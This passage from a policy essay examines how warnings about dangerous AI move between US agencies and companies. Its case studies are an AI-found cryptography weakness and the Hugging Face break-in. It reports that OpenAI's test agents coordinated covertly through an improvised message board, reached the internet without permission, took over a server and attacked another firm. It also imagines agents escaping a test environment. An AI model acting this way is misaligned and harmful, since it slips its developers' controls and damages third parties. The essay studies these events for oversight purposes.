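By November CISA seemed to have lost influence again. The White House had set up an AI task force, and Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, noted that CISA was absent from public discussions of it. Experts told Geller that without CISA the group could struggle to work with the operators of critical infrastructure. The June order had given CISA a role in designing the tests, so its formal jurisdiction was not in doubt. Trump's distrust and the staff cuts explain its absence better than a rival agency's ambition does. Its absence still matters for warnings, because those operators are used to hearing about threats from CISA.

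CAISI had meanwhile become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new name probably has little to do with the dispute, since "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center as industry's main government contact for testing commercial systems. Its duties include leading unclassified evaluations of risks from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and coordinating with the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and the White House's science office.

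In an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), however, two former officials said that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about this. Critics feared that political appointees or the AI industry could get findings changed or toned down. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

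Money might matter as much as the reporting line. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Transformer found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents for some of their latest models credited the British institute with finding several weaknesses and CAISI with none. CAISI may have found weaknesses that the companies did not publish. But if it found fewer because it had fewer people, officials had a reason unrelated to rivalry between agencies to look elsewhere for testing.

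The new reporting line is consistent both with the White House wanting control over what the centre releases and with a reorganisation around the president's AI programme. It could get warnings faster to the president, who can order other agencies to act, but an informal report may leave no written record to hold officials to.

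## Which mechanisms would act on an AI warning sign

An AI warning sign is a test result or incident suggesting that an AI system could cause severe harm, or is beginning to. Agencies and companies have only recently begun to send one another warnings of this kind, so predictions about them rest mostly on an argument from older cases:

1. Evidence that an AI system is dangerous will often arise in one agency or company while the power to act lies in another.
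2. The agencies concerned are rivals.
3. Credit and blame, secrecy rules, doubt about the source, jurisdiction and mission can stop or delay warnings between rivals.
4. Some warnings about AI will therefore be lost or delayed.

Premise 1 fails when the company that built a model can deal with the danger alone. A company can stop a test or hold back a release without asking anyone, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But Anthropic could not fix the flaws Mythos found in other people's software or stop a competitor from building a similar model. The premise is most plausible for dangers like these.

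Sometimes agencies may have no warning to withhold, discount or ignore, because a company has told nobody about the model that shows the warning sign. *Under the Radar* (2026), by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration, points out that the government's voluntary testing framework applies to models that developers plan to release. Often only a company's own staff use its most capable models. The institute estimates that in early 2026 these were about two months ahead of public models.

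One objection to premise 2 is that the agencies have different skills and could work well together. Many warnings will also come from companies, which do not compete with agencies for budgets or authority. However, the 2026 dispute was over the job of testing advanced models, so at least some officials see one another as competitors. The overlap may be growing. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the NSA, explains in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Horowitz, that a June 2026 presidential memorandum directs national security agencies to build their own means of testing AI. The Biden administration had sent such testing through NIST, which houses CAISI.

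Premise 3 has the most evidence against it. The boundary between agencies was not the main reason that nobody acted on the CIA's cables about two of the 9/11 hijackers or on the FAA controllers' proposals. The argument over the wall in August 2001 shows that a mechanism can stop a warning even when nobody wants it stopped, but no one knows how often this happens. The cases support the premise as worded, with "can", but probably not a stronger version.

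Even if all three premises are true, they show only that some AI warnings will be lost. Any large government will lose some warnings about any subject, and the loss matters little if the same evidence arrives by another route. It is more useful to ask which AI warnings are most likely to fail, and why.

### Three invented warnings

In the first invented case, the NSA finds in testing that an unreleased model can take control of the pumps in water treatment plants. CISA would have to tell the plants' operators.

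In another scenario, the government's AI testing centre, here called by its older name, CAISI, finds that a model gives expert help with making a dangerous virus. The company developing the model plans to release it in two weeks. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, which lead the voluntary framework, could ask the company to wait.

In the last case, a company reports to CISA, the FBI, the NSA and CAISI that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment and entered another firm's computers.

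The table judges how likely each mechanism is to stop or weaken each warning.

| Mechanism | Hacking capability | Help with biological weapons | Escaped agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit and blame | Weak: the NSA has the whole finding and can claim credit by announcing it | Uncertain: CAISI needs a success but may fear embarrassing an American company | Strong: the company is reporting its own failure |
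| Secrecy rules | Strong: the tests are classified and most operators have no clearance | Uncertain: the details are dangerous, but CAISI can send its conclusion without them | Weak: the company can share what it likes, apart from trade secrets |
| Doubt about the source | Weak: few people know more about hacking than the NSA | Uncertain: officials may doubt CAISI, but others can repeat the test | Weak: companies seldom invent evidence against themselves |
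| Jurisdiction | Uncertain: it depends on whether the NSA wants to advise the plants itself | Strong: accepting the finding strengthens CAISI's claim to a larger role | Uncertain: the agencies may all claim the problem or all avoid it |
| Mission | Weak: protecting networks is central to both agencies | Strong: none of the three lead agencies is mainly concerned with disease | Strong: the problem is not central to any agency's mission |

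The hacking warning should reach CISA easily, but an engineer at a water plant might then receive only an instruction to replace the pump controllers, with no explanation. In the worked example, a shortened file left B's officials just below the 5% at which they should act, and an instruction without any evidence might be even less persuasive. The NSA also breaks into foreign systems, some of which may use the same pumps, so it has its own reason to keep the technique secret.

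The biology warning could fail even if everyone who receives it believes it. The voluntary framework's tests cover only hacking, and the America First Policy Institute recommends similar tests for biology only once those capabilities are advanced enough. If the lead agencies accepted CAISI's finding, they would be admitting that the framework has a gap that CAISI is better placed to fill. They might neglect the problem while resisting CAISI's attempts to take it on, much as the Navy did with mines.

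Some doubt about the biology warning would be reasonable, because a model that answers questions well may still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory. Fear of blame is harder to judge. Two directors left CAISI between April and July, which might make its staff cautious about delaying a major product, but might also make them eager to show what the centre can do.

With the escape warning, unlike the hacking warning, the company can share the evidence freely but no agency clearly has to act on it. The FBI investigates crimes, but no person intended the escape. CISA can help the other firm secure its computers, the NSA can look for foreign involvement, and CAISI can test the model. All four could do their jobs well without anyone finding out why the agents escaped or whether they would do it again.

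Suppose preventing the next escape costs 50 units, and the chance of a 1,000-unit disaster is again 10%. CAISI regards 400 units of the loss as its concern, CISA 300, the FBI 200 and the NSA 100, so their expected losses are 40, 30, 20 and 10. None of them will spend 50 alone, although their combined expected loss is 100. They could split the cost, but somebody would first have to bring them together.

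### The Hugging Face break-in

Something close to the escape warning happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* and Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, add details about the contacts with Hugging Face.

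| Date | Who | What they learned or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI | Saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reach the internet without permission |
| 27 June | OpenAI's responders | Traced a security alert to a hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it |
| 5 July | OpenAI's responders | Found that somebody or something had taken control of an internal server, and shut it down |
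| 6–7 July | OpenAI | Told the server software's developer about a flaw, then resumed the tests |
| 11–13 July | The agents | Broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Announced an attack by an AI agent and said it had told law enforcement, but did not know whose agent it was |
| 19 July | OpenAI | Detected suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Connected the two incidents |
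| 21 July | OpenAI | Told the public |

For about six weeks before the attack, only one company held the evidence, and it had the power to stop the tests. Premise 1 was therefore false for most of the episode, and no agency could have mishandled the warning during that time. OpenAI wrote that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered that agents were communicating.

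Something like an agency's sense of mission may explain this. The responders' job was to deal with a compromised server, and they did so quickly. It was other people's job to ask whether the agents' cooperation revealed something worrying about the models. But the published timeline does not give the responders' reasons, and they may just have been busy. OpenAI conceded that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to a faster response. That is probably true, although messages between agents must have looked much less important in May than they did in August.

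From 16 to 20 July, Hugging Face knew that agents had attacked it, but OpenAI had the records showing whose they were. Hugging Face did not know whom to warn privately, so publishing was sensible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the same day to ask whether it had been affected, but the companies took another four days to realize they were investigating the same attack. There is no sign that competition caused the delay.

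Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, confirmed from outside OpenAI how serious the incident was. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated when OpenAI meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 joined the attack. They did not investigate OpenAI's response, so they did not check the company's account of who knew what.

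In the table of invented warnings, blame is a strong obstacle to reporting an escape, but OpenAI went public a day after making the connection. By then Hugging Face had announced the attack and called in the police, so silence would have been risky. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in the following weeks Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during tests. The two companies may have kept quiet until another company had taken most of the criticism, or may not have looked for such incidents until OpenAI reported one.

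Blame can also affect the investigators. Wijk and colleagues disclosed that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. They stood by their conclusions.

The public response weakly supports the judgment about mission. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the breaches led some government leaders to renew calls for curbs on AI. Politicians may call for new rules because no agency is clearly responsible under the existing ones, but they also call for them after incidents that an agency is handling well.

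### The cryptography warning

In December 2026 a different warning reached agencies that had good reason to want it. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography uses mathematics to protect messages, payments and software. The weaknesses do not affect the government's newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

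The companies wrote that they had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are withholding the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders cannot check how promptly they reported them. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) gives a rougher timeline without naming sources. According to the article, the two companies, and to a lesser extent Google, told both the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. The private discussions began in the summer, and the administration asked the companies to pause this work.

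On 2 December the NSA (2026) publicly told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026) reports that the prime minister's office also agreed with the NSA.

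The warning fitted the missions of the agencies that received it, and each had specialists who could judge the mathematics. Two companies had reached similar results separately, which made a mistake less likely. The remedy, post-quantum standards, already existed, and governments had been planning the move to them for years, so they could accept the warning without deciding who should take on a new task.

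The NSA's mission could also have discouraged the warning, because its staff break codes as well as protect them, and a weakness that nobody else knows about is valuable to a codebreaker. VandeHei reports that the NSA nevertheless issued its public warning sooner than the companies had expected, which counts against the suspicion that it wanted to keep the weaknesses for its own use. The earlier months of silence are consistent with either that motive or a responsible wish to prepare before alerting attackers.

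Secrecy caused more trouble once the agencies had to warn everyone else, because they did not say which algorithms were weak. In a message quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, asked readers to act on trust. He wrote that his company had been briefed and that it was "a big deal", but that he could not give all the details. Experts who spoke to Geller (2026) for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they too wanted businesses to move quickly.

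The agencies also seemed to contradict one another. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) describes a joint statement in which the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director's office said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA issued more urgent advice the same day. The two statements are compatible, because adversaries can store secret messages now and decrypt them years later, which matters more to a spy agency than to most consumers. But two days earlier Anthropic had published an unrelated theoretical attack on some of the replacement standards, and many people struggled to tell the announcements apart. Even cybersecurity experts reportedly found it hard to judge how serious the threat was (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*), and by 5 December a US official was assuring reporters that people did not need to hoard food.

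Britain accepted the warning but kept its timetable, which gives the most important systems until the end of 2030 to adopt post-quantum protection. Whitehouse insisted that the deadlines were not optional and said that about 70% of British internet traffic already had such protection. The existing plan may well be good enough, but the FAA also thought its rules were good enough before the collision near Washington. Outsiders cannot assess Britain's decision without knowing what the weaknesses are.

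This warning resembles the invented hacking case, and it fits the judgments in the table fairly well. The agencies' missions helped the warning get through, and secrecy weakened it before it reached the public. But it is a poor test of rivalry, because the original senders were companies and Britain's agency does not compete with the NSA for American budgets or authority.

### What is different about AI

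An agency that doubts a warning about AI can sometimes repeat the test by putting the same questions to the same model. Other warnings were harder to check, since the CDC needed a tissue sample from the Bronx Zoo and nobody could repeat an informant's conversation. How conclusive a repeat test is depends on the finding. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that anyone can verify a complete attack by running the code. A subtler result may need a formal proof, and experts then have to check that the proof establishes the right claim.

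A repeated test is less informative if it repeats the same mistake. In the worked example, a second alarm from an equally reliable, independent test would raise the chance of a real threat from 10% to 55%. But if two thirds of the false alarms come from a flaw in test questions that both agencies use, a second alarm would raise the chance only to about 14%. A sceptical agency would learn more by writing its own questions.

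To repeat a test, an agency also needs access to the model. CISA waited about two months for Mythos Preview, and the model that drove most of the Hugging Face attack was a prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. According to Greenblatt (2026), the one other model involved accounted for about 5% of the activity. The voluntary framework mentions models under development, but the America First Policy Institute finds it unclear whether that gives the government access to them. Incidents are even harder to repeat. Wijk and colleagues worked from records that OpenAI supplied, and estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of access to its models, which OpenAI provided free.

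A company can also warn several agencies at once, as the AI companies apparently did with the NSA and CAISI. This makes it harder for any one agency to suppress the warning. If each of three agencies independently has a 40% chance of acting, the chance that at least one acts is about 78%. But each may do less if it knows that the others have the same warning, as happened before the attack on the Capitol. If their chances of acting fall to 15% each, the combined chance is about 39%, slightly lower than the 40% from warning one agency alone. The company could avoid this by naming the agency it expects to act and sending the others copies.

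Outside evaluators such as METR can publish findings that a government agency would have to keep secret or might prefer to. METR does not need a rival agency's permission to describe a danger, and an official who reads its report concedes no authority to anyone in government. But METR depends on companies for access to their records. OpenAI set the scope of the Hugging Face investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. The researchers wrote that, except where they noted it, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. That is reassuring about this report, but a company with something worse to hide might not invite outside researchers at all.

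Finally, agencies may have less time to act on a warning about AI. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* reports that allied intelligence officials said in June that AI-powered attacks on advanced systems were months away, not years. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies gave a similar warning in August. Many of these companies sell AI or security products, so they gain if customers believe them. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about six weeks after a team first saw them misbehave. The Transportation Department has 90 days to reply to most NTSB recommendations, and an agency with the same deadline would not yet have had to reply when the break-in happened.

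Suppose the 10% chance of disaster is spread evenly over the next 100 days. If B takes 50 days to rerun the test and obtain approvals, half of the danger has passed before it acts. B can then prevent an expected loss of only 50 units, which is no more than prevention costs. If the same chance were spread over 1,000 days, B could still prevent an expected loss of 95 units after a 50-day delay. Checks that are sensible for a slow threat can therefore use up most of the value of a warning about a fast one. B could reduce the damage from delay by taking cheap precautions while it checks, such as asking the company to pause a test.

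### Gold Eagle as a channel

The US government has created Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that uses AI. Experts who spoke to Geller (2026) for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* thought the government's promises about it were overblown, but said it could help organisations decide which flaws to deal with first.

That help could be valuable, because AI models may find flaws faster than people can fix them. In the worked example, when only two reports in a hundred were real and B's staff could not tell which, B could not justify acting on any. If a clearinghouse could rank both real threats among the top ten, each of those ten reports would carry an expected loss of 200, and B should act on all ten and leave the rest. Sorting reports this way addresses noise, which has probably stopped more warnings than rivalry has.

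A shared clearinghouse could also reduce some of the problems with the hypothetical hacking warning. If a water plant receives all its warnings from one place, it doesn't have to compare advice from the NSA with advice from CISA. But if the NSA classifies the evidence, the plant still gets an instruction without an explanation. The agencies might also compete to run the clearinghouse, or assume that once they have sent it a report, somebody else is responsible for the warning.

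It would help much less with warnings about anything other than flawed software. No patch stops a model from explaining how to make a virus. One product update could not have fixed the cryptographic weaknesses either, because they are in mathematics that many products share.

The Hugging Face case shows the limits of such a channel. On 6 July OpenAI reported a flaw to the developer of the server software, as companies routinely do, and a clearinghouse could have passed that report on to other users. But the more important news was that agents had been working together against their developer's intentions. This was not a flaw in anyone's product, and the news did not reach the leaders who needed it.

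The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. The researchers would try to establish why the agents misbehaved and how their training contributed. Somebody would then be responsible for answering the question that all four agencies could neglect in the invented case, but an agency would still have to take responsibility for acting on the answer.
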